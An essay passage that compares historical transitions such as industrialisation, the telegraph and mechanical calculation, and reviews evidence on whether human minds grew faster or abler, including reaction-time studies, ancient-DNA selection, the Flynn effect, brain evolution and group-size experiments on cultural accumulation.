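Joel Mokyr emphasises useful knowledge in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) and *The Enlightened Economy* (2009). He distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to do something, and argues that the two began to advance each other once learned societies, lectures, encyclopaedias and letters had made it easy to find out what others knew. In the 1750s, for example, the engineer John Smeaton built model water wheels, varied one feature at a time and measured the output. He found that wheels turned by water falling from above were about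 twice as efficient as wheels pushed by water from below, and published his results for any millwright to use. On this account, ideas per hour rose because inventors had better methods and better access to what was known.

A common objection is that many early inventions used no science. The spinning jenny, a frame that let one person spin many threads at once, needed only wood, wire and ingenuity. Mokyr replies that Britain also had an unusual supply of skilled mechanics who could make a rough idea work. This seems right, but it supports the importance of craft training more than that of the Enlightenment.

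E. A. Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) argues that an economy that depends on plants for heat, fodder and timber can use only as much energy as its land captures from the sun each year. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half by 1700 and more than nine-tenths by the 1850s. Replacing the coal burned in 1850 with firewood would have required more woodland than the two countries' combined area. Coal can explain how growth continued without hitting a limit, but it can't explain on its own why people invented the machines that used it, since other places had coal too. In Wrigley's account, the acceleration was mainly in the work that engines and furnaces did, and thinking had little role in it.

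Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), explains Britain's industrial inventions by prices. British labour was expensive and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal paid for themselves there first. He calculates that a spinning jenny earned a return of about 38 percent a year in Britain, 2.5 percent in France and a negative return in India, so an equally clever Indian carpenter would have had no reason to develop one. His argument is about how much effort people put into invention and which problems they work on.

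Humphries and Schneider (2019) challenge Allen's wage figures in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*. They collected evidence on what hand spinners earned and found their wages low, which would remove much of the incentive to mechanise spinning, his best example. Allen disputes their reading of the records. His argument about cheap coal is less affected, because a steam engine that wastes fuel is worth building only where fuel costs almost nothing, and the first engines pumped water out of mines.

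None of the three explanations requires British people to have thought faster or better than their grandparents, but a fourth comes closer to doing so. In *Precocious Albion* (2014), Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda argue that British workers were better fed than the French, and that this made them taller, stronger and quicker to acquire skills. But their direct evidence concerns height, wages and apprenticeship, and the effect on mental ability is inferred. Better nutrition would also explain why Britain was ahead of France more easily than why Britain sped up when it did.

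### Messages by wire

The electric telegraph is the clearest case of faster communication without faster thinking. Before 1866, news took about ten days to travel between New York and Liverpool by steamship. After engineers completed a lasting cable under the Atlantic that summer, it took about one day.

In *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018), Claudia Steinwender used daily newspaper reports to measure one effect of the transatlantic telegraph cable on the cotton trade. American merchants bought cotton in New York and sold it in Liverpool. Before the cable, they had to guess what the Liverpool price would be when their ships arrived. Afterwards they could act on the previous day's Liverpool price. The average price gap between the two markets fell by about a third, and exports rose.

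The new cable shortened the merchants' wait for messages but did not speed up their decisions. Suppose two engineers exchange ten questions and answers across the ocean, with ten days of thought in each round. They need 300 days if each message takes ten days to arrive, and 120 days if each takes one day. Messages that are ten times as fast finish the work only 2.5 times sooner, because thinking takes up 100 of the 120 days. In practice few engineers could have afforded this, as a twenty-word message on the cable cost £20, several months' pay for a labourer.

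### Arithmetic outside the head

Calculation is the one mental task that people have sped up enormously, so it is the closest historical parallel to a machine that thinks faster.

The first big gain in calculation came from the tables of logarithms that John Napier published in 1614, which turn multiplication into addition. The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace later remarked that logarithms had doubled the life of the astronomer by shortening his labours. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced new tables by dividing the work among many people. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group broke them down into simple steps, and several dozen people with little mathematics only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage noticed that this made the work suitable for a machine, but calculating machines remained uncommon in offices until the late nineteenth century.

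William Nordhaus traced computing from clerks with pencils to the computers of his day in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He converted every device to a common measure of performance and compared performance with cost. Depending on the measure, computing improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, or 41 to 46 doublings. Most of the improvement came after a sharp break around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones.

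No comparable change occurred in the economy, which had stopped accelerating by the 1970s even as the cost of arithmetic fell many thousandfold. The example of the engineers shows one reason. If calculation takes a tenth of an engineer's working day, a machine that does it instantly lets her work at most 1.11 times as fast.

That calculation leaves out tasks that nobody would attempt at the old speed. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by arithmetic. He estimated that it would take 64,000 people to calculate as fast as the weather changed. His own trial, a six-hour forecast, took him about six weeks and predicted an enormous change in air pressure on a day when the pressure hardly moved. In 1950, a group that included von Neumann used the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to produce 24-hour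 forecasts that each took about 24 hours to compute.

The forecasts required both a fast computer and different equations. Richardson's equations allowed small errors in the starting data to grow into huge false waves, so a faster machine would have given him the same wrong answer sooner. The meteorologist Jule Charney had worked out simpler equations that filtered out these waves.

### The transitions compared

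The confidence ratings in the table are judgments about how directly the evidence bears on each entry. No one measured how fast foragers or Sumerian scribes thought, so "no known change" in thinking speed gets a low rating for the older transitions, even though nothing suggests it changed. Ability ratings are somewhat higher for farming, because it arose independently in several places, and for writing, because of the Vai study.

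| Transition | Number of minds | Thinking speed | Ability | Tools and storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Large rise over millennia (high) | No known change (low) | No sign of a rise; poorer childhood health in many regions (medium) | New crops, stored food, settled villages (high) |
| Writing | Little direct effect (medium) | No known change (low) | No general rise from literacy alone (medium) | Records that outlast their writers (high) |
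| Printing | Faster growth of cities with presses; effect on totals unclear (medium) | No known change (low) | Unknown (low) | Far more copies at lower cost (high) |
| Industrialisation | Large rise in population (high); probably a larger share inventing (medium) | No known change (low) | Possibly better-fed workers in Britain (low) | Machines, coal and easier access to knowledge (high) |
| Telegraph | No direct effect (medium) | None; only messages sped up (high) | None (high) | Much shorter waits for news (high) |
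| Calculation | Fewer people needed for each sum (high) | Trillionfold for one task, in machines (high); none in people (medium) | No general rise known (low) | Tables, methods and computers (high) |

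## Whether human minds became faster or more able

Researchers have only indirect evidence of how minds changed across the great transitions. Physiologists can estimate how much faster thought could have become. Psychologists have reaction times from as far back as the 1880s, and geneticists have DNA from thousands of ancient skeletons.

### How fast nerves carry signals

A nerve cell sends signals along a fibre, and thicker fibres carry them faster. *Comparison of Multi-Compartment Cable Models of Human Auditory Nerve Fibers* cites measurements in cats in which signal speed rose by about 6 metres per second for each extra micrometre of diameter. A fibre must therefore be twice as thick to carry signals twice as fast, which gives it four times the cross-section. A nerve of the same size then has room for only a quarter as many fibres. *Mechanical control*, a 2026 review of how animals control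 their movements, describes this as a trade-off between responsiveness and resolution.

Nerve signal speed differs little among land mammals. According to *Scale Effects between Body Size and Limb Design in Quadrupedal Mammals*, signals travel at nearly the same speed in a 5-gram shrew as in a 3.7-tonne elephant, whose nerve fibres are only about twice as thick.

Signals travel slightly faster in human brain cells than in those of rats, but they have farther to go, so people are no quicker. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) puts the speed of signals in dendrites, the branches through which a cell receives its input, at 0.9 metres per second in people and 0.7 in rats. Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025) report the experiments behind this comparison in *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*. They also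 found that a signal takes about as long to travel from one cell to the next in the human cortex as in rodents, although the path is almost 50 percent longer in people.

Even this comparison is between species that separated tens of millions of years ago. There is no sign that farmers had faster nerves than foragers. Thicker nerve fibres could never have produced a large gain, because a fibre one micrometre thick would have to become a millimetre thick to carry signals a thousand times faster.

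### Ten bits a second

Another approach is to measure how fast people take in or give out information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits per second in almost any activity. For example, an advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

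Typists might be limited by their fingers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. These competitors study the cube first and turn it afterwards. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a champion who memorised one in 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Competitors spend roughly equal time looking and turning, which suggests that their hands aren't the limit. The rates for all the activities in the article range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

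*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) reports a higher rate for speech, about 39 bits per second. Ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). The researchers multiplied syllables per second by the information in each syllable, which is larger when the syllable is harder to guess from the one before. Spanish speakers say more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers but put less information into each, so their information rates are nearly the same. A speaker needs almost eight syllables a second to reach 39 bits at 5 bits per syllable, and about five at 8 bits per syllable.

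Separating the sounds of speech from its words makes the estimates for speech and typing easier to reconcile. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives 39 bits per second for the sounds and about 13 for the words. The figure for words is close to Zheng and Meister's own figure for listening to English.

The similarity across languages suggests a limit that all human brains share. But all 17 languages come from societies with farming and writing, so the result can't show whether those inventions changed the limit. Zheng and Meister's sources range from laboratory experiments in the early 1950s to recent video-game competitions. A tenfold change in human speed over those seventy years would be visible, but a 20% change would be too small to distinguish from the differences between tasks.

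Researchers also disagree about whether to count unconscious processes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025), but he thinks unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a published comment in which he and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the control of movement carries most of a person's information. This objection matters less for the history of invention than for brain science, because invention depends mainly on deliberate thought.

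A more serious problem for this purpose is that bits of output don't measure how much thinking produced them. A chess player who spends twenty minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or 0.004 bits per second. The rate would be the same if she had thought twice as deeply in that time.

### Were the Victorians quicker?

Simple reaction time is the delay between a signal and a person's response, such as pressing a button. It has the longest record of any measure of mental speed, because Francis Galton tested thousands of visitors to his London laboratory between 1884 and 1893. He got averages of 181 to 189 milliseconds, while many recent studies report between 230 and 400. In 2013 Michael Woodley, Jan te Nijenhuis and Raegan Murphy concluded that people had become slower since Victorian times and that general intelligence had declined.

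Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, suspected that equipment delays had inflated modern reaction times. Screens take time to show an image and computers take time to register a click, which together can add up to 100 milliseconds to a measurement. They measured and corrected for the delays in their own equipment, and found an average reaction time of 213 milliseconds among 1,469 adults in New Zealand. They also accepted an argument, based on Galton's notebooks, that he had recorded each visitor's fastest response out of three. In that case, his visitors' true averages would have been 35 to 43 milliseconds longer than his published figures, and slightly longer than the New Zealanders' average.

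In *The Victorians were still faster than us*, Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015) replied with four large British studies of young adults, which they corrected for the same kinds of problem.

| Study | Middle year of testing | Corrected average (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Galton | 1888.5 | 208.5 |
| Wilkinson and Allison | 1980 | 225 |
| Der and Deary | 1984.5 | 230.9 |
| Deary and Der | 1987.5 | 237.8 |

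Woodley of Menie and his colleagues calculated that reaction times had slowed by 22.8 milliseconds a century. The result is fragile, because Galton's is the only early study and the corrections to two of the later ones come to about 60 milliseconds, far more than the supposed change. The three modern studies also differ by 12.8 milliseconds in seven and a half years, which would be a slowing of 170 milliseconds a century if it were real, but much more likely comes from differences in method. The youngest New Zealanders averaged 200 milliseconds, which is faster than the Victorians even after the team's correction.

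For *Secular Slowing of Auditory Simple Reaction Time in Sweden (1959–1985)*, Madison, Woodley of Menie and Sänger (2016) tested 7,081 Swedes of different ages, which avoided comparing old equipment with new. They estimated that reaction times slowed by 3 to 16 milliseconds over 27 birth years. But the later-born people were also younger when tested, so the estimate depends on how much of the difference between age groups the researchers attributed to ageing.

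Even a real slowing would be weak evidence of a change in ability. A review cited in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* found a correlation of only −0.22 between simple reaction time and general intelligence. The standard deviation is 15 points for IQ scores and was 27 milliseconds for reaction times in the New Zealand sample. If the link between individuals also held between generations, which is doubtful, a slowing of 22.8 milliseconds would correspond to a drop of about 3 IQ points. Neither side in this dispute thinks people became faster, which matters more for the question of earlier singularities.

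### Brain size and selection since the ice age

Human brains stopped growing long before anybody farmed, so brain growth can't explain farming, writing or industry. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021) that brains have shrunk in the last 3,000 years, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely on the knowledge of others. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no sign of shrinkage in the last 30,000 years. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, which left few from the period of the supposed change.

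A brain can improve without getting bigger, and researchers can look for signs of this in ancient DNA. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), a Harvard team led by Ali Akbari and David Reich analysed the DNA of 15,836 people from Europe and the Middle East, looking for gene variants that became steadily more or less common over the last 10,000 years, beyond what migration or chance would produce. The team found 479 such variants, while earlier studies had identified only about 21, according to Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought*. Infobae's *La evolución humana se aceleró en los últimos 10.000 años* (2026) reports that selection sped up as farming spread and again in the Bronze Age.

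The team also calculated polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, weighted by how strongly each predicts a trait in people today. Some scores changed by about one standard deviation over the period, and those for cognitive performance rose. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* found a similar rise in a general cognition score among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. A separate score for language ability, based on a small set of fast-evolving regions of the genome, stayed flat for nearly 20,000 years. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* (2025) found no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia over the last 15,000 years, so writing does not seem to have made people innately better readers.

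These scores come from modern industrial societies, where a variant may predict test results because it helps people sit still in school. Akbari and his co-authors say it is unclear how the scores relate to whatever helped people survive in the past. Infobae quotes two outside geneticists with similar doubts. Iain Mathieson finds the evidence for single variants solid but has reservations about the evidence for complex traits, and Shamil Sunyaev thinks it is very hard to guess the biology behind the statistical signal.

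Migration can also be mistaken for selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024) traces the difference in height between northern and southern Europeans to steppe ancestry rather than selection. Akbari's method is designed to separate the two, but a small bias can add up over thousands of variants. Farming also began independently in several places, so a result from West Eurasia can't explain what happened in China or Mexico.

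Even if the rise was real and one standard deviation in the score meant a full 15 IQ points, the gain would average 0.15 points a century over 10,000 years. One standard deviation would mean much less today, because these scores predict only a small part of the differences between people. Selection at 0.15 points a century could have made later farmers slightly more able than the first ones, but it is far too slow to account for an industrial revolution.

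### Rising test scores

Scores on intelligence tests rose much faster than that in the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put the gain at about three IQ points a decade. In one of them, *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from 1909 onward for nearly four million people in 31 countries. Scores on abstract puzzles rose by about 4 points a decade, and scores on tests of acquired knowledge rose by about 2.

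A gain of thirty IQ points in a century would be a huge increase in intelligence if the tests measured the same thing throughout. An average person from 1900 would score about 70 by the standards of 2000, low enough for a psychologist to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Flynn did not believe people's grandparents had been so limited. He thought schooling and modern work had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, as Luria's schooled villagers did with the white bears.

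The pattern of the gains supports him. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on a test that asks what two things have in common, but only about 2 points in arithmetic. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general ability, or *g*. If *g* had risen, the tests that measure it best should have shown the largest gains. In their meta-analysis *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found a correlation of −0.38 between how well a test measures *g* and how much scores on it rose. This counts against a large rise in *g* but does not exclude a small one hidden by bigger gains in particular skills.

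Research on schooling has found similar results. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated, from studies of more than 600,000 people, that an extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. But in a group of Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) found that education had improved particular skills and probably not *g*. This report counts such skills as ability only if they help people solve problems they haven't been taught to solve. Abstract puzzles are close to being such problems, so some of the gain may count. Better nutrition and less childhood disease may also have raised IQ scores.

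The rise in test scores has stopped or reversed in some places. A review cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and a wider synthesis found declines in 13 countries on four continents. Some researchers attribute the declines to genes, on the theory that less able people have had more children. *Secular trends in physical growth, biological maturation, and intelligence* has good evidence against this from Zurich children born between 1978 and 1993. From the earlier to the later birth years, scores rose at age 4 but fell at ages 9 and 14. Each group had the same genes at every age, so something that happened as the children grew up must have caused the change. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and the fall between brothers in the same family, which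 also points to the environment.

The dates also count against the Flynn effect as an explanation of industrialisation. Income per head in Britain had been growing for more than a century by the time IQ test records began. If scores had risen by three points a decade since 1760, the average Briton then would have had an IQ of 28 by the standards of 2000, too low to live independently. The gains must therefore have started later or been much smaller at first. World output had stopped accelerating by the 1970s, while scores in many countries were still rising. The Flynn effect seems more likely to be a result of industrial society than one of its causes, though it could have helped to sustain invention in the twentieth century.

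### Three times the brain of *Australopithecus*

The growth of brains in the human lineage is a much older change and a better candidate for an intelligence acceleration. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres some three million years ago. *Homo erectus* averaged around 900, and people today have about 1,350. Thomas Püschel and colleagues (2024) found that most of this growth happened gradually within species rather than in jumps between them. Over the whole period, brain size doubled about every two million years, compared with every 34 million years for the largest animal brains in Hanson's growth modes.

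Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses this history to argue that improvements in intelligence can bring large returns without ever greater effort. Natural selection, which has no foresight and works by small random changes, did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also notes that a brain about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, rather than a hundred times, was enough for humans to reach the Moon, given better internal organisation.

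Yudkowsky argues more carefully about energy. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and a mutation might have let it do the same work with 19 percent. If more thinking had been of little use, natural selection would have kept that saving, and brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. They grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the extra food it required. Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little from this about how large the returns were, or about what a bigger brain would achieve with the same organisation.

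The growth in brain size that Yudkowsky points to also leaves open why the extra thinking was useful. Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, has argued that humans pulled ahead of other animals mainly because they could copy one another's innovations and build on them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case at length in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In his view, bigger brains were useful because there was more and more culture to learn, so his theory also predicts that brains would grow.

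Henrich gives examples of people who had modern brains but lacked the knowledge of the local culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate the same fern, nardoo, but did not prepare it properly, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Henrich also cites an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children were about as good as chimpanzees at judging space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. But the gap in reasoning between adult humans and adult apes is much wider.

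Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that culture was a one-time gain, so a species that can already accumulate knowledge can't gain the same advantage again by becoming more intelligent. He answers that people may have only just crossed this threshold, since they can't copy whole skills directly between minds. He also asks why so much followed from the printing press if speech had already brought most of the benefit. This is a good reply to the claim that no gains from sharing remain, but the gains it describes come from better sharing, so it does little to support his case that better brains made the difference. His stronger point is that chimpanzees who could transfer skills perfectly would probably still never understand linear algebra.

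Dates could help decide between the two accounts. If abler brains were the main cause of technological progress, technology should have improved as brains did. But stone handaxes changed very little for over a million years while brains were growing, and the great acceleration came after growth had stopped, which favours Hanson and Henrich's account. Skulls don't show how a brain was organised, however. If geneticists found that an important change in the brain's wiring spread shortly before technology took off, and only in the population where it took off, that would favour Yudkowsky's.

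Comparisons that hold either brains or culture fixed are more informative. Kanzi, a bonobo raised around people, learned to use a few hundred symbols but never came near what an ordinary child learns, so access to culture is not enough without a human brain. People in Tasmania had modern brains but lost tools after the sea cut them off, which shows how much depends on contact with others. If brains and culture multiply each other's effects, as both cases suggest, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them, just as one cannot say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

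Yudkowsky uses von Neumann to illustrate how much a better mind can add when the culture stays the same. Von Neumann had the same libraries as his colleagues and a brain nowhere near twice the normal size, yet he produced far more than twice as much science as an average person. That suggests large returns to ability in a society already rich in knowledge, but he is an extreme case, chosen as an example because of what he achieved. Also, natural selection improved human brains over millions of years; early humans did not use their growing intelligence to redesign them. So even on Yudkowsky's reading, human evolution is a precedent for high returns to better minds, but not for the feedback loop that Good described.

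## Experiments on group size, copying and invention

If Henrich is right about culture, a population could invent more without any of its members being cleverer. Historical comparisons can't test this cleanly, because large populations also differ from small ones in diet, schooling and much else. Experimenters can assign people to large and small groups at random, so that ability and thinking speed are the same on average in both. Any consistent difference in results must then come from the number of people or from how they share what they know.

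Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain whose neurons are people. In their view, inventions come from lucky accidents, new combinations of old ideas and small improvements, and all three become more common when more people are in contact. They point out that at least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, and that Newton and Leibniz both discovered calculus. Such cases suggest that neither Newton nor Leibniz was indispensable, but not that ability was unimportant, since both men were exceptional.

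### Why a larger group might get ahead

The simplest reasons are that a larger group contains more inventors, and that it is less likely to lose a skill when a few people die, as *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* explains. Henrich added a third reason in a 2004 model of copying. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but results vary by an amount that depends on β, and a lucky few surpass their teacher. The best of them becomes the next teacher. With *N* learners, the average change in the best skill per generation is

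change = β × (ln *N* + 0.58) − α

where ln is the natural logarithm. If α is 5 and β is 1, a group of 20 loses 1.4 points of skill per generation, a group of 83 stays level, a group of 1,000 gains 2.5 points and a group of 10,000 gains 4.8. People in the small and large groups have the same capacity to learn, as *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* notes.

In this model, multiplying the population by ten always adds 2.3 points. If a point stands for a fixed percentage improvement in technology, going from 1,000 to 10,000 people nearly doubles the rate of progress, whereas in Kremer's model it would rise tenfold. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, a 2025 simulation study, also found that accumulated culture grew with the logarithm of population. If better technology feeds more people, as Kremer assumed, but population affects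 technology only through its logarithm, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date, so copying alone would not produce a mathematical singularity.

Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, object that Henrich's model works as claimed only if people reach implausibly high levels of skill. They prefer the risk hypothesis, that people make more elaborate tools where failing to find food is more dangerous.

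### Groups of two to sixteen

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment, published by Maxime Derex and his colleagues in 2013, in which 366 male students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net on a computer, then made their own over 15 rounds. Between rounds, they could see the other members' scores and study one person's tool. Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* reports that tools in larger groups were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and that larger groups were more likely to keep both kinds of tool in use.

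Andersson and Read reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups did worse. Part of the difficulty with any such experiment is choosing the right comparison. A group of 16 is more likely than a pair to contain one very good toolmaker, so its best tool would usually be better even if nobody learned from anybody else. Eight separate pairs have as many chances of including one, so an experiment would have to compare the group of 16 with eight pairs taken together to show that contact raises the rate of invention per person.

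Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues (2014) varied the number of people each learner could copy. In their first experiment, students learned to use an image editor, and each could consult either one or five people from the previous laboratory generation. After ten generations, only the chains with five teachers had improved. The second experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster and further with one teacher. Learners mostly copied the best performer, though in the first experiment they also borrowed from the next best. Kempe and Mesoudi also found a benefit of larger groups in a jigsaw task with 80 participants (*An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*).

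An experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had 543 students fold planes and measured how far the planes flew. Some students saw either one, two or four planes from the previous generation before folding their own. Others worked alone and folded eight planes in a row.

| Planes each student could see | Change in flight distance from first to eighth generation |
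|---|---|
| None (worked alone) | +1.38 m |
| One | +1.21 m |
| Two | +0.22 m |
| Four | −0.23 m |

The larger groups started with better planes to copy and a wider choice, but people who saw more planes copied each of them less closely. Fay and his colleagues think this happened because four planes were too many to remember. Students also had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, while participants in the arrowhead and knot experiments could go straight to the best performer. An earlier paper-plane experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen also found no benefit from seeing more planes.

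Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments that support an effect of group size and two that do not. Larger groups seem to help when people can easily find the best example to copy, which may partly explain the disagreement. Finding that example is itself a mental skill, and Wilks (2022) argues that choosing the best model or combining several may require capacities unique to adult humans. If so, adding people speeds up invention only if each person's mind is able enough.

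### Six people, arranged differently

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, kept group size at six and varied only who could see whose work. The participants were 144 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, so there were 24 groups. Each student had 72 attempts to mix three ingredients into a remedy for an imaginary virus. Two early discoveries led to separate lines of development, A and B, and a group could get past the third discovery in either line only by combining the two lines.

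In half of the groups, all six students saw one another's remedies after every attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs, and from the 36th attempt on, students occasionally visited another pair.

| Arrangement | Made third discovery in A | Made third discovery in B | Made both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six connected | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Three pairs with visits | 92% | 67% | 58% |

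The fully connected groups did better at first, but on average they found no better remedy after their first 35 attempts. Students adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts in almost 70 percent of cases, so everyone was soon pursuing the same line of remedies. Every set of pairs that made both discoveries combined them.

These groups were the same size, had the same average ability and made the same number of attempts. In the formula for the rate of invention, only ideas per hour of thinking differed. If one society made such combinations and another did not, a historian would have no reason to infer a difference in intelligence.

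How much isolation helps depends on the task. An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that better-connected groups were better at searching a map for the most rewarding spot, but players could move from any spot to any other in one step, so nobody got stuck on a poor one. Derex and Boyd also made copying effortless in their experiment. Small isolated groups would lose skills when a craft takes years to learn, so Derex and Boyd expect some intermediate level of contact to work best. Muthukrishna and Henrich think more contact would still help real societies, because they are much more loosely connected than laboratory groups.

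### A faster wheel, no better understood

The experiments described so far measured performance, but not whether people understood their tools better as the tools improved. Derex and three colleagues tested this with 140 students in Lille, in an experiment published in 2019. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 arrangements. Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub make it easier to set spinning, and an off-centre balance can give it a better start.

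The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. The reward depended on how well both of them did. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. That closed roughly seven-tenths of the gap between the first person's average and the maximum of about 154. The average score on the prediction test was 4.60 out of 10 for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth.

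In 14 other chains, students also wrote down a theory of the wheel for their successor. Wheel speed rose at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that covered both principles, 32 got one that covered a single principle, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, since they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

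This matters for archaeology because people often infer better minds from better tools. If a bow can improve over generations of archers who don't understand it any better than their predecessors, its quality is poor evidence of their intelligence. The students did need some intelligence, but it did not have to increase. They sped up the improvement by concentrating on a promising part of the range instead of trying arrangements at random.

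In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in Gothenburg with 90 participants. The wheels again got faster, but the team thinks the prediction test was a bad measure of understanding. Test scores were unrelated to the speed of people's wheels or the quality of their written theories. Participants had practised building wheels, but the test asked them to compare pictures of wheels. When the researchers instead graded the theories from 0 to 4, the grades rose by about 0.4 points a generation over the first four generations, and better theories tended to accompany faster wheels.

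The criticism of the test is convincing, so the flat scores in Lille are weaker evidence than they first appear. But the grades do not show that understanding made the wheels faster, because someone who inherits a fast wheel also has a better example to describe. And every chain in Gothenburg passed on written theories, so the study can't show whether understanding grows when people inherit only the wheels. A third experiment, in Lyon, adds to the doubt about the Lille result. François Osiurak and his colleagues found that people's technical understanding improved when they reproduced a predecessor's wheel, and argued that such reasoning is important to technological progress.

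The wheel also had a fixed best arrangement, so the experiment is better evidence about how people improved a bow or a plough than about how they came to build a steam engine. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* gives the example of chimpanzees that sharpen branches with their teeth. Generations of copying might perfect the biting, but even skilled biting crushes the fibres, so further progress requires a different physical principle. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that understanding also becomes more useful when circumstances change, because someone who has lost the usual material needs to know why the old technique worked.

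### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Henrich devised his model to explain why Tasmanians lost tools after rising seas separated them from the mainland. He argued that the islanders had become too few to keep up difficult skills. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that such models work only under implausible conditions and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Fay and his colleagues cite another critical review, according to which Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but made more complex things, including canoes and clothes. If so, Tasmanian technology changed more than it declined overall, and Tasmania is weaker evidence for the value of contact than writers have often assumed.

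The Pacific comparison is better because it has more than one case. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies at the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Islands with more people tended to have more tools and more complex ones, as did islands in closer contact with others. The relation is roughly logarithmic, as in Henrich's model. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five to six times as many kinds of tool.

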